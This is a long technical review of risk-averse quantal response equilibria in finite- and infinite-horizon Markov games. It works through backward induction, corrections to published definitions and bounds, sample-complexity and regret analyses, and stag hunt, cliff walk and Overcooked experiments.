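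Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok made a similar criticism of quantal response equilibrium in 2008. They proved that it can match any pattern of behaviour in any single matrix game unless we make strong enough assumptions about the noise. The RQE fits do make specific assumptions, because they fix the penalty and the regulariser in advance. But they also allow each player her own ε and τ in each game, which restores much of that flexibility.

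A better test would estimate the parameters in some games and use them to predict play in others. If all the players in Selten and Chmura's 12 games shared one pair of parameter values, that pair would have to account for 24 frequencies. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey did something closer to this with a different model of risk aversion, and found that their estimates were fairly stable across games.

All 13 games are variants of matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, so they have no good and bad equilibria to choose between. A coordination game such as the stag hunt would be more revealing, because the easy class predicts that two equally cautious and equally noisy players will hunt hare more often than stag.

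## How is the risk-averse equilibrium extended to a finite-horizon Markov game?

Once we know how the players will behave later, each state and step of a Markov game is a matrix game whose payoffs are the action values. Mazumdar and colleagues use this to extend the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) to finite-horizon games. Working backwards from the last step, they compute action values with nested risk and solve each stage game for an RQE instead of a Nash equilibrium. The idea is sound, but the published definition is missing a minus sign, and it treats noise at later steps differently from the algorithm meant to satisfy it.

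### Two penalties at each step

Mazumdar and colleagues use separate penalties for the risk from opponents' actions and the risk from the next state. D_pol charges an imagined adversary for changing the opponents' action probabilities, and D_env charges another for changing the transition probabilities. Both can differ between players, and the factor 1/τ is now part of the penalty. In terms of payoffs, the values of a product Markov policy π are

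Qᵢₕ(π; s, a) = Rᵢₕ(s, a) + min over P̃ of { Σ P̃(s′) Vᵢₕ₊₁(π; s′) + D_env(P̃, Pₕ(· | s, a)) },

Vᵢₕ(π; s) = min over p of { πᵢᵀQᵢₕp + D_pol(p, π₋ᵢ) },

where πᵢ and π₋ᵢ are the action probabilities in state s at step h, and all values after step H are 0. The first line adjusts the future for transition risk, separately for each joint action. The second adjusts for the risk that the opponents choose badly for player i. It uses the aggregate form of risk aversion, so her own mixing does not count as risk.

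Without risk aversion, these are the ordinary Bellman equations, and with one player they describe a standard problem in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives a reason for keeping the two penalties separate. Opponents change their policies as they learn, but the transition probabilities stay the same, so a player may want to be more cautious about one than the other.

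To make the players noisy as well, Mazumdar and colleagues subtract the regulariser:

Vᵢₕ(π; s) − εᵢνᵢ(πᵢₕ(· | s)).

They call a product policy a Markov RQE if no player can raise this number in any state at any step by changing only her action probabilities at that step.

### The backward algorithm

The algorithm for finding a Markov RQE assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. It has five parts:

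1. Set all values after the last step to 0, and start with h = H.
2. For every player, state and joint action, calculate the action value from the reward and the recorded values for step h + 1, using D_env to adjust for transition risk.
3. In each state, treat these action values as the payoffs of a matrix game and find an RQE of it.
4. Record the RQE as the policy for that state and step, and record its value to each player.
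5. Move to step h − 1 and repeat until step 1 is done.

In the two-step stag hunt, both hunters have ε = τ = 1, use the log-barrier regulariser, and have entropic risk for both the partner's action and the next state. At the last step, the action values are the rewards. In Rich, each hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.256, as in a single stag hunt. The risk-adjusted score is 2.41 and the regulariser subtracts 1.66, which leaves 0.75. In Poor, the hunters' actions don't affect the rewards, so they choose each action with probability 0.5. The score is 0 and the regulariser subtracts 1.39, which leaves −1.39.

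Now we can calculate the payoffs at Start. If both hunt stag, the rest of the game is worth

−ln(0.9e^(−0.75) + 0.1e^(1.39)) ≈ 0.19,

and after any other joint action it is worth −0.80. Hunting stag together is therefore worth 4.19, hunting it alone is worth −0.80 and hunting hare is worth 2.20. In the RQE of this stage game, each hunter again chooses Stag with probability 0.256.

So the prospect of a second hunt has almost no effect on cooperation, although hunting stag together now gains about 1 more relative to the alternatives. The adversary cancels this gain by making the partner less likely to hunt stag. It lowers that probability from 0.256 to 0.110 in a single hunt, and to 0.087 at Start, where the hunter benefits more if the partner hunts stag.

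### Why the condition ignores rewards and transitions

The main guarantee for the algorithm is Theorem 4 in Mazumdar and colleagues' paper. It requires D_pol to be jointly convex and

εᵢ ≥ Σⱼ ξ*ⱼᵢ for every player i, summed over the other players,

where ξ*ⱼᵢ is the correction coefficient from the matrix-game proof and usually equals 1/τⱼ. The algorithm's output is then a Markov RQE, and the players can find the RQE of each stage game by no-regret learning against their imagined adversaries.

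This is the same condition as for an n-player matrix game. Rewards, transition probabilities and D_env affect the stage games only through the payoffs, and the matrix-game result holds for any payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues point out in the 2024 version that D_env can therefore come from any well-defined risk measure. In the stag hunt, a hunter with unlimited caution about transitions would always expect Poor, whatever the joint action. Start would then become an ordinary stag hunt, which the same condition covers.

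A condition that doesn't depend on the payoffs is more useful here than in a game played once. In a matrix game, we could look at the payoffs and choose enough noise to make the problem easy. In a Markov game, we don't know the payoffs at Start until we have solved Rich, and they can grow with the number of steps, so we would have to check a condition that depended on them again at every stage.

With two players, the theorem requires ε₁τ₂ ≥ 1 and ε₂τ₁ ≥ 1 in the usual cases, but the weaker condition ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1 is enough because each stage game is a two-player matrix game. With three or more players and entropic risk, the gap in the matrix-game proof recurs at every stage, and the repair based on monotonicity also applies at every stage. The condition matters only for computation. Every stage game has an RQE for any ε and τ, so a Markov RQE always exists by backward induction.

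No-regret learning gives approximate equilibria. As with coarse correlated equilibria (CCE), errors of at most δ in each stage game add up to at most Hδ for whole policies over H steps, provided that the recorded values include the regulariser. An error at a later step does not grow as it is carried back to the first step, because adding a constant to all future values adds the same constant to a risk-adjusted score.

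The work is proportional to the number of states times the number of steps, but each stage game still needs a payoff for every joint action.

### Policies that players can follow on their own

A Markov RQE is a product policy, so each player can randomise alone, without the shared random signal that a CCE requires at each step. According to Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), RQE policies have two advantages over correlated equilibria: they are Markovian, and players can execute them independently. With a finite horizon, only independent execution is a real difference, because the CCE computed by backward induction is also Markovian.

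In some cases, the players can compute their policies independently. With two players, entropic risk, the log-barrier and 16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1, every stage game has exactly one RQE, so players who run the algorithm separately get matching policies. In the two-step stag hunt, risk-neutral hunters have to agree on one of nine Markov perfect equilibria (ignoring what happens in Poor), while the risk-averse, noisy hunters have only one equilibrium.

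In this equilibrium, each hunter's expected total payoff is only 3.81, compared with 5.95 if they toss a new shared coin at each step and 4.5 if they always hunt hare. A risk-neutral hunter in this equilibrium could gain 0.69 by switching to Hare in both states. The algorithm therefore solves a game in which the players' preferences make the problem easier, rather than the original game for risk-neutral players.

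### The missing minus sign

The formulas above differ from the printed ones in one respect. Mazumdar and colleagues define V as a cost, so smaller is better, but Q as a payoff, and they add the cost V from step h + 1 directly to the reward at step h. Taken literally, their formulas make an action look worse when it leads to a better future.

Suppose both hunters are risk-neutral and will hunt stag in Rich, which is worth 4 to each, or −4 expressed as a cost. The table shows player 1's payoffs at Start with the printed sign and with the corrected sign.

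| Joint action at Start | Printed sign | Corrected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Stag, Hare | −2 | 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 1 | 5 |
| Hare, Hare | 1 | 5 |

With the sign as printed, the hunters want to avoid Rich, so Hare is better than Stag even if the partner is certain to hunt stag.

Zhang and Mazumdar insert the minus sign in their 2025 paper on infinite-horizon games, so that both V and Q are payoffs. Their 2026 paper is also consistent, but treats both as costs. The algorithm in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* again adds a cost to a reward, although the formulas in its analysis of entropic risk treat the value as a payoff. The mistake is easy to correct and does not affect the condition in Theorem 4, which holds for all payoffs. It matters mainly to anyone implementing the algorithm from the printed formulas.

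### Noise at one step or at every step

The other problem is that the definition subtracts the regulariser only at the step where the player is considering a change, and omits it from the values she carries back from later steps. As a result, a policy can pass every one-step check and still be easy to improve.

A one-player example is enough to show this. Suppose she has nothing to decide at step 1, and at step 2 she chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Let ε = 1 and let the regulariser be negative entropy, so she follows the logit rule. She chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731. Her expected reward is 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582, for a sum of 1.313. Choosing the better action for certain would give her only 1, since it has no entropy. She has no reason to change anything at step 2.

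Now look at the same choice from step 1.

| Policy for step 2 | Value at step 1 if later entropy does not count | Value at step 1 if entropy counts at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| Better action for certain | 1 | 1 |

If later entropy does not count, she would gain 0.269 by changing her policy for step 2 to the sure action. This gain doesn't violate the definition, because at step 1 she may change only what she does at step 1. When she reaches step 2, she wants to randomise again. If entropy counts at every step, the quantal response is better whether she judges it at step 1 or step 2, and no change to her whole policy can help.

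Counting the regulariser at every step restores the one-step deviation principle, which says that if no player can gain by changing her policy at a single step, none can gain by changing it at several. The earlier proof then works if every value includes the regulariser. Raising the later values still cannot lower the value at step h, because both risk adjustments are monotone and the regulariser at step h depends only on the player's policy at that step.

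The proof also requires the value a player maximises at step h to be the same value she carries back to step h − 1. The two differ if the regulariser is applied only at the current step.

Mazumdar and colleagues' algorithm does carry back the regularised value, both in the 2024 version and in the supplement to the ICLR version. It therefore finds an equilibrium with noise at every step, while the definition describes one with noise at the current step only, and the two equilibria can differ. Suppose a player first chooses between states A and B. In A, her two actions give rewards of 1 and 0. In B, they give 0.9 and −10, so there she almost always picks the first action.

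| | A | B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later entropy does not count (definition) | 0.731 | 0.900 | 0.458 |
| Entropy counts at every step (algorithm) | 1.313 | 0.900 | 0.602 |

The algorithm's output does not satisfy the printed definition here, because the player could gain about 0.04, as measured in that definition, by changing her choice at step 1. Theorem 4 is therefore not quite correct as stated, but either of two small changes would fix it. One is to count the regulariser at every step in the definition and leave the algorithm as it is. The other is to keep the definition and have the algorithm carry back values without the regulariser, although the player can then still gain 0.269 in the first example by changing a later step.

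Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) make the first change, which they contrast with the "one-step bounded rationality" of the earlier work. They define a Markov RQE by comparing a player's policy with every other Markov policy she could use. The algorithm and regret measure in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also carry the regularised value back.

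Which choice is more realistic depends on why the player randomises. If her noise consists of mistakes, it doesn't benefit her, and she should expect to earn 0.731 at step 2. Planning to choose the sure action doesn't help, because she won't manage to carry out the plan. McKelvey and Palfrey take a similar view in their 1998 extension of quantal response to games with several moves, where players value the future at its expected payoff under noisy play. If the noise stands for small, changing advantages of each action that the player sees just before she chooses, the extra 0.582 reflects the value of being able to pick whichever action is better at the time. For artificial agents, entropy may be part of the objective that their designers chose, in which case it makes sense to count it throughout.

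Counting entropy at every step affects which states a player prefers. In the example with A and B, she prefers A partly because both of its actions are tolerable, even though she expects a lower reward there. With four actions, entropy can add as much as ε ln 4 (about 1.39ε) at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, this maximum is larger than any possible reward.

The log-barrier, by contrast, lowers the value of every state, by at least 1.39ε with two actions and 5.55ε with four. This minimum is the same in every state, so it does not affect any decision. The reduction beyond the minimum is larger in states where one action is much better than the others, since the player then uses the worse actions less often. In the two-step stag hunt, the log-barrier reduces the advantage of Rich over Poor from 2.41 to 2.14. The probability of Stag at Start rounds to 0.256 with either advantage.

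### The same ε in a longer game

The effect of ε in a matrix game depends on its size relative to the differences in payoff, but in a Markov game those differences often depend on how many steps are left. Suppose a player with ε = 1 follows the logit rule and chooses between two actions, one of which gives her 0.5 more at each remaining step, including the current one.

| Steps left | Difference in total payoff | Probability of the better action |
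|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The same player is close to random at the end of the game and almost perfectly rational 20 steps earlier. Rescaling the rewards does not help. If we divide them all by 20, she chooses sensibly at the first step with probability 0.62, but her choice at the last step is almost random because the difference there is now 0.025.

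This may be realistic, since people may think harder about decisions with lasting consequences. But with a fixed τ, larger stakes also make the players more cautious. If a single choice at Start fixed what the hunters would catch for ten steps, hunters with ε = τ = 1 would choose Stag with probability 0.033 instead of 0.256. The equilibrium remains easy to compute, but in early decisions with large stakes the players come close to preparing for the worst case.

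A designer who doesn't want this could make ε proportional to the number of steps left and τ inversely proportional to it. The conditions for computing an equilibrium apply to each step separately, so they would still hold. Mazumdar and colleagues use fixed penalties for simplicity but note that the penalties could vary from step to step.

### The cliff walk

Mazumdar and colleagues test the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid world with two agents, where some cells form a cliff. Each agent has its own goal and can move up, down, left or right. The reward is 0 for a step, 1 for reaching the goal and −2 for falling off the cliff. An agent that falls stays stuck there for the rest of the 200-step episode.

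An agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in one of the other directions at random. When the agents are close together, the probability of moving as intended drops to 0.5. Next to the cliff, this raises the chance of slipping over the edge from about 3% to about 17% per step. The agents therefore have a reason to keep apart, although neither gets a reward or penalty directly from the other.

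The two versions of the paper describe the proximity rule differently. In the 2024 version, the probability drops when the agents are "within a grid apart". In the main text of the ICLR version, it drops when they are "at least a grid cell apart", which would make it safer for them to stay together. In the ICLR caption, as in the 2024 text, proximity increases the randomness, so the wording in the ICLR main text is probably a mistake.

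Both agents use entropic risk with the log-barrier, and the same τ applies to the other agent's actions and to the transitions. The state consists of both agents' positions, so there are up to 36² = 1,296 states and about 259,000 stage games over 200 steps. Each is a 4 × 4 matrix game, which Mazumdar and colleagues solve with the gradient method from their matrix-game experiments, where they used 10,000 gradient steps per game. A third agent would increase the number of stage games to more than nine million, each with 64 joint actions.

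Agent 1 starts in the fifth row and agent 2 in the second, both in the third column. Mazumdar and colleagues compare two settings of ε and τ that satisfy the theorem's condition and show each agent's most likely path.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 more risk-averse | Takes a longer route away from the cliff | Keeps away from agent 1 and the cliff, and never reaches its goal |
| Agent 2 less risk-averse | Waits in a corner until agent 2 has passed, then goes to its goal | Takes a riskier path and reaches its goal |

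In the second case, agent 2 becomes bolder and agent 1 responds by waiting, an effect that a single-agent model of risk would not capture. In the first case, agent 2 is cautious and gives up the reward to stay out of danger.

This is more an illustration than a test, because it shows only a few typical paths. It does not report average rewards or how often the agents fall, and it includes no comparison with risk-neutral agents or another equilibrium concept. Agent 2's risk aversion and bounded rationality both change between the two settings, so we cannot tell how much each contributes to the change in its behaviour. The 2024 version describes Agent 2's failure to reach the goal as "less rational", but a sufficiently cautious agent could rationally avoid the goal.

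A second experiment uses a different penalty for transitions, based on the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities. Mazumdar and colleagues observe that the agents are less wary of the cliff along the horizontal axis than with the Kullback–Leibler penalty. However, they also changed the reward for falling to −100 and the reward for the goal to 20, added a cost of 0.1 per step and halved the horizon. Any of these changes could explain the difference. Scaling up the rewards alone, with ε and τ fixed, would make the agents less noisy and more cautious.

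## How much data does it take to learn the equilibrium?

The backward algorithm for a Markov RQE requires the rewards and transition probabilities. Players who don't know them must estimate them from data, and errors in the estimates can change the policy they compute. Learning is easiest with a simulator that players can query in any situation. Learning by playing the game is harder because players see only the states that their own policies reach.

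### Learning from a simulator

Mazumdar and colleagues assume a simulator that takes any state, step and joint action and returns the rewards and a random next state. They query it N times for each combination. The rewards are not random, so one query is enough to learn them. They estimate the transition probabilities from observed frequencies. For example, if 880 of 1,000 queries for (Stag, Stag) at Start lead to Rich, the estimated probability is 0.88. They then run the backward algorithm on the estimated game as if it were the real one, an approach called a "plug-in" method.

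Their Theorem 5 bounds how much a player could gain by deviating from the resulting policy in the real game. The proof first compares the values of one fixed joint policy in the two games. Let eₕ be the largest error in any player's value at step h, and let dₕ be the largest total error in an estimated transition distribution, Σ |P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) − Pₕ(s′ | s, a)|. The theorem assumes that the transition penalty D_env changes by at most L times the total change in the real distribution. Errors in later values do not grow on their way back, so

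eₕ ≤ eₕ₊₁ + L dₕ, and therefore e₁ ≤ L(d₁ + … + d_H).

With N samples, the total error in a distribution over S states is on the order of √(S/N). More precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ, every dₕ is at most √((14S/N) ln(2SHM/δ)), where M is the number of joint actions.

The computed policy is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, so no deviation is profitable there. Any real gain must come from errors in the two values that the player compares, one for keeping her policy and one for deviating. The gain is therefore at most 2e₁, and since 2√14 is less than 8,

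gain ≤ 8HL √((S/N) ln(2SHM/δ)).

To keep the gain below η, we solve for N:

N ≥ 64H²L²S ln(2SHM/δ) / η².

The condition printed in the theorem is different. It uses δ for both the accuracy and the failure probability, and it has N on both sides. Once common factors cancel, it requires the error bound to be at most N instead of at most η. In a game with 10 states, 10 steps and two players with four actions each (with L = 1 and δ = 0.05), about 90 samples per combination satisfy the printed condition, but the error bound is then about 89. That bound is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no player can then earn more than 10.

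The printed total, NSM, should also be multiplied by H because the method samples each step separately. This factor is unnecessary only if the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so that all steps can share samples. The table shows how many samples the corrected formula requires for η = 0.1, with L = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Game | Joint actions | Samples per combination | Total samples |
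|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step stag hunt | 4 | 530,000 | 13 million |
| 10 states, 10 steps, 2 players with 4 actions | 16 | 71 million | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 states, 10 steps, 10 players with 5 actions | 9.8 million | 156 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Going from two players to ten only about doubles the samples needed per combination, because the number of players, M, appears inside a logarithm in that count. But the method has to sample all 5¹⁰ joint actions in every state at every step. V-learning avoids this, but it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium.

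These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and the first is far higher than necessary. In the two-step stag hunt, only the probability of reaching Rich is unknown, and a direct calculation with the same penalty shows that about 4,000 samples for each joint action at Start are enough.

Theorem 5 covers only deviations at a single step. If the regulariser is included at every step, the same bound holds for deviations to a whole new policy, with no extra factor of H. This is because the computed policy is then an equilibrium of the estimated game against all such deviations, and the bound on e₁ applies to every policy.

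### Rare events and cautious players

The Lipschitz assumption is that D_env changes by at most L times the change in the distribution. It holds with L = 1 if the penalty is the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities. A player with this penalty treats every next state as at most 2 better than the worst one, because if the difference is larger, the adversary gains by moving all of that state's probability to the worst state. Rich is worth 4 more than Poor if both hunters will hunt stag there, but this player would count it as only 2 more. Mistakes about transitions therefore matter less to her.

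The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty behind entropic risk does not satisfy the assumption, because its term −P̃(s′) ln P(s′) grows without limit as the real probability P(s′) approaches zero. Mazumdar and colleagues use this penalty for the transitions in their main cliff-walk experiment, so Theorem 5 does not cover that experiment. The experiment also uses the true transition probabilities, so it doesn't test the plug-in method. They say similar guarantees are possible for a broader class of penalties, but do not prove them.

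We can extend the proof to entropic risk, but at a high price. If the values of the possible next states differ by at most B, an error in the transition probabilities changes the entropic score by at most

(e^(τB) − 1)/(2τ)

times the total error. This number takes the place of L. For a nearly risk-neutral player it is B/2. For τ = 1 and B = 10 it is about 11,000, and since L is squared in the formula for N, the required data grow by a factor of about 120 million compared with L = 1.

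Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 9.99, but its entropic score with τ = 1 is only 6.86. With 500 samples, there is a 61% chance of never seeing the state worth 0, in which case both estimates are 10. A risk-neutral player then overestimates by 0.01 and a risk-averse player by 3.14.

### Learning by playing

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, by Gonzales, Horwitz, Mazumdar and Ratliff, studies players who have no simulator and may face too many states to list. The paper represents each combination of state, joint action and step by a vector φ of d features. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in φ, so players can use what they learn in one state to learn about others.

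Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, is a form of optimistic value iteration. ("RQRE" is their abbreviation for RQE.) Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step:

1. For each past transition at step h, add the reward to the risk-adjusted value of what follows under the current policy.
2. Fit a linear function of φ to these totals by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights.
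3. Add a bonus for combinations that differ from those the players have tried, and cap the result at B, the largest possible value.
4. Treat these optimistic action values as the payoffs of stage games, and compute an approximate RQE of each one that is needed.

The players then follow the new policy for one episode and add what they saw to the data. The bonus is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Λ summarises the features seen so far. If every combination has its own feature, the bonus is β/√(λ + n) after n visits to that combination, where λ is the ridge penalty. The calculation is centralised because it needs every player's actions and rewards.

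Linear features save data only if d is small. With a separate feature for each state and joint action, d is SM at each step, so the number of joint actions matters as much as before.

Risk aversion also makes the linear assumption harder to satisfy. Suppose Rich is worth 4 and Poor 0, and three joint actions lead to Rich with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and otherwise to Poor. The second action's features lie halfway between those of the other two, and so does its expected future value. But with τ = 1, the three entropic scores are 2.15, 1.16 and 0.67, while a linear function would put the middle one at 1.41. Gonzales and colleagues assume that action values are linear in equilibrium, but their proof uses linearity for every policy that comes up during learning.

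### What the regret bound says

For each episode, Gonzales and colleagues calculate the most that any one player could have gained by switching to her best policy while the others kept theirs. They measure this gain in risk-adjusted, regularised value from the starting state, and the player can change her policy at every step. Regret is the sum of these gains over K episodes, which differs from its meaning in a repeated matrix game. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gain goes to zero, so a policy from a randomly chosen episode is likely to be close to an equilibrium.

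Their ε is the inverse of ours. In our notation, if players have at most A actions each and the regulariser is negative entropy, the bound is

regret ≤ Õ(B√(Kd³H³)) + KH(e_env + e_pol + e_eq), with B = H(1 + ε ln A).

The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The three errors come from estimating transition risk, evaluating the risk from opponents and solving the stage games. The paper's bound also includes a constant, L_env, that measures how much the transition-risk measure can magnify errors in later values. We can leave it out because the axioms for convex risk measures ensure that L_env is never more than 1.

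After we divide by K, the first term falls as 1/√K. For a fixed accuracy, doubling the number of features requires eight times as many episodes, and doubling the number of steps requires 32 times as many. More rational players have a smaller ε and so a smaller B. With four actions, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 roughly halves the first term, because entropy adds less to the range of possible values. Risk aversion enters only through the three errors, which do not shrink as K grows.

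The bound is too loose to be of much use for games of realistic size. One of the paper's experiments has d = 200, H = 75 and K = 5,000. With these values, the first term alone allows an average gain of about 26,000B, ignoring constants and logarithms, but no gain can exceed B.

The proof relies on optimism, meaning that the bonuses make the estimated action values at least as high as the real ones, with high probability. The estimated value of a stage equilibrium is then at least the real value of a deviation, apart from the three errors. A player can therefore gain by deviating at most the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the value of the policy it plays. That amount depends on the bonuses along the way, which shrink as the players collect data.

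This argument is standard for risk-neutral players, but its last step has a gap when players are risk-averse. The proof weights errors by the real probabilities, while the score depends on the probabilities chosen by the imagined adversary. Suppose Rich is worth 4, Poor is worth 0 and τ = 1. After both players hunt stag at Start, the game moves to Poor with probability 0.1, but the adversary raises this to 0.86. If the value of Poor is too high by a small amount x, the score at Start is too high by 0.86x, whereas the proof would give 0.1x. Errors can therefore matter a lot even in states that players rarely visit. With entropic risk, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to e^(τB) in a single step, so a correct bound may need a factor of that kind.

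A related problem is how to estimate transition risk in the first place. From a single next state, a player learns nothing about how much the outcome varies. With m samples of the next state, Gonzales and colleagues bound e_env by a multiple of

(1/τ) e^(τB) √(ln(nH/δ)/m),

where n is the number of players. They draw these samples from an estimated transition model. In a large state space, where players may never return to the same state, a good model is itself hard to learn.

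### The cost of solving the stage games

The error e_eq depends on how many rounds the players spend learning each stage game. Suppose two players, each with six actions, use no-regret learning against their adversaries, and ε and τ satisfy the conditions for the learning to produce an RQE. Under the worst-case bound, it takes about 570,000 rounds to reduce the error in one stage game to 1% of the payoff range. Keeping the total error over 75 steps at 1% takes about three billion rounds per stage game.

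RQRE-OVI also has to solve many stage games. As written, it updates the total for every past transition before each episode, so it solves more than 900 million stage games over 5,000 episodes of 75 steps. In the experiments, Gonzales and colleagues keep only the most recent 500 or 1,000 transitions, update less often and stop the solver after at most 100 iterations.

The explicit regret bound uses entropic risk with entropy, but the known conditions for easy computation fail for this choice of penalty and regulariser at every ε and τ. The log-barrier satisfies those conditions, but it can lower a policy's value without limit, so no finite B covers all policies. In two-player games, using the reverse divergence with entropy avoids both problems if ε and τ are large enough.

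### When small errors change the equilibrium

Gonzales and colleagues compare their method with NQ-OVI, an earlier algorithm by Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo that computes a Nash equilibrium of every stage game. They object that a tiny error in the payoffs can make the chosen equilibrium change abruptly. In their example, two players each get 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. A rule that picks the better equilibrium switches from the first action to the second as α rises past 1.

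This jump is harmless if both players make it together, because both equilibria are worth about 1. It matters more if the players prefer different equilibria. Suppose matching on the first action gives 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, matching on the second gives them 1 and 2, and the rule picks the equilibrium with the higher estimated total. An error of 0.001 can then change player 1's value by 1, which changes the stage games at earlier steps.

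An RQE that moves smoothly with the payoffs cannot jump like this. The strong monotonicity condition for matrix games guarantees a unique RQE that moves smoothly. Strong concavity of each player's own objective is not sufficient, because risk-neutral logit players also have strongly concave objectives, and they have three equilibria in the stag hunt with ε = 0.25. Gonzales and colleagues claim that the RQE is always unique and always moves smoothly, and the journal version repeats the claim of uniqueness, but their argument relies only on this concavity.

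Even then, errors can grow as we work backwards. An error in the payoffs at one step slightly changes the opponents' policies, which changes the player's value by more than the original error. That value then becomes part of the payoffs one step earlier. If each step multiplies the error by 1.5, an error at step 10 becomes 38 times as large by step 1. Gonzales and colleagues obtain a bound that grows only in proportion to HB, but they assume the estimated action values are already accurate in every state at every step.

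Players can have little to gain by deviating even if their policy is far from the exact equilibrium. Theorem 5 and the regret bound concern only this gain, and its errors add rather than multiply. NQ-OVI has a regret bound of the same form, with H in place of B, if it is given a Nash equilibrium of each stage game. Smoothness matters when we want the policy itself to converge, or when players compute their policies separately from slightly different data.

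### Robustness to a different partner

Risk aversion also offers some protection against opponents who do not behave as expected. If C is a player's risk-adjusted score in a matrix game, before subtracting the regulariser, her expected payoff against any opponent strategy p is at least

C − (1/τ) D(p, π₋ᵢ).

This follows from the definition of C as a minimum. For example, a hunter with entropic risk and τ = 1 who hunts stag and expects her partner to do so with probability 0.9 has a score of 2.15. If the true probability is 0.5, the penalty is 0.51, so her expected payoff is at least 1.64. Its actual value is 2.

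Gonzales and colleagues describe this as protection against all opponents within some distance of the expected one. That distance depends on the payoffs as well as on τ. Here, the hunter prepares for a partner who hunts stag with probability as low as 0.14. If a shared stag were worth only 1, she would prepare for a probability only as low as 0.77. The same τ therefore gives different amounts of protection in different states.

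They test the idea in two simulated environments. In the first, two agents walk around a 9 × 9 grid, pick up a stag or a hare, and meet to collect their payoffs. If both bring a stag, each receives 4. An agent with a hare always receives 2, and an agent with a stag receives nothing if the other doesn't have one. Hares are close to the starting points and stags are in the corners. In the second environment, Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 for each onion soup they deliver, plus smaller rewards for steps along the way.

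| | Stag hunt | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 75 | 100 |
| Actions per agent | 6 | 6 |
| Features | 200 | 685 |
| Training episodes | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The baselines are NQ-OVI and a risk-neutral version of the new algorithm. A larger τ means more caution in the theory but less in the experiments, so the results below refer to caution instead of τ.

In the stag hunt, the least cautious agents learned to hunt stag together and earned a combined total of almost 60 per episode. The most cautious hunted hare and earned about 20. Both baselines mostly hunted stag and earned totals in between. Gonzales and colleagues then replaced the partner's action, with some probability, with a fixed one, such as always moving in the same direction. The cautious agents kept a larger share of their original reward, but agents that start at 60 can lose half of it and still earn more than agents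 that keep all of 20.

The results in Overcooked are more favourable to risk aversion. When agents played with the partners they had trained with, caution reduced reward only slightly, and NQ-OVI did somewhat worse than the others. When a fixed action replaced 30% of the partner's choices, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while both baselines and the less cautious agents kept less than 40%.

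Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents that had never played together. Moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much as their NQ-OVI partners, while the risk-neutral version earned about as much as NQ-OVI, which suggests that the gap came from caution rather than noise. But both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so any gap must come from the smaller rewards for tasks such as picking up a plate. A cautious cook could therefore earn more than its partner by doing more of those tasks, without the pair delivering more soup.

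All these results come from one training run per setting. The 200 test episodes average out chance within a game, but they do not show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour.

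## What changes when the game has no last step?

Backward induction works because all values are 0 after the last step, so the players know the payoffs at that step and can work back from them. A game that goes on forever has no last step, so its players usually discount future rewards instead. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a player with γ = 0.9 looks about 10 steps ahead and a player with γ = 0.99 looks about 100.

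Players who accept a small error can stop planning at a distant step and work backwards. But with γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, their policy needs separate action probabilities for each of about 460 steps. A stationary policy needs only one set, and Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) note that practitioners typically use stationary policies. For risk-neutral players, even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find.

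### Values that depend on themselves

Suppose the hunters play the stag hunt at every step while they are in Rich. They stay there with probability 0.9 if both hunt stag and 0.5 otherwise. Poor is permanent, and the reward there is zero. To write down the stage game in Rich, we need the value of Rich, which depends on how the hunters play that same stage game.

With γ = 0.9, always hunting stag gives V = 4 + 0.9 × 0.9V, so Rich is worth 21.05 to each risk-neutral hunter. Always hunting hare gives V = 3 + 0.9 × 0.5V, so Rich is worth 5.45. Both policies are stationary equilibria. In each case the action values Q are a fixed point, meaning that if the players use the chosen equilibrium of the stage game with payoffs Q, their action values are again Q.

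In two-player zero-sum games, Shapley's method finds the fixed point by starting from any guess and repeating the backward step. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes this as imagining the players at the "edge of the infinite horizon". Changing each payoff in a zero-sum matrix game by at most Δ changes the game's value by at most Δ, and discounting reduces this bound to γΔ. Each update therefore shrinks the gap between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, which makes the update a contraction. By Banach's fixed point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

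This argument fails in general-sum games. Suppose only player 2 has a choice. She gets 1 from A and 1.01 from B, while player 1 gets 4 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. She picks B, so player 1's value is 0. If her payoff from B falls by 0.02, she switches to A and player 1's value jumps to 4.

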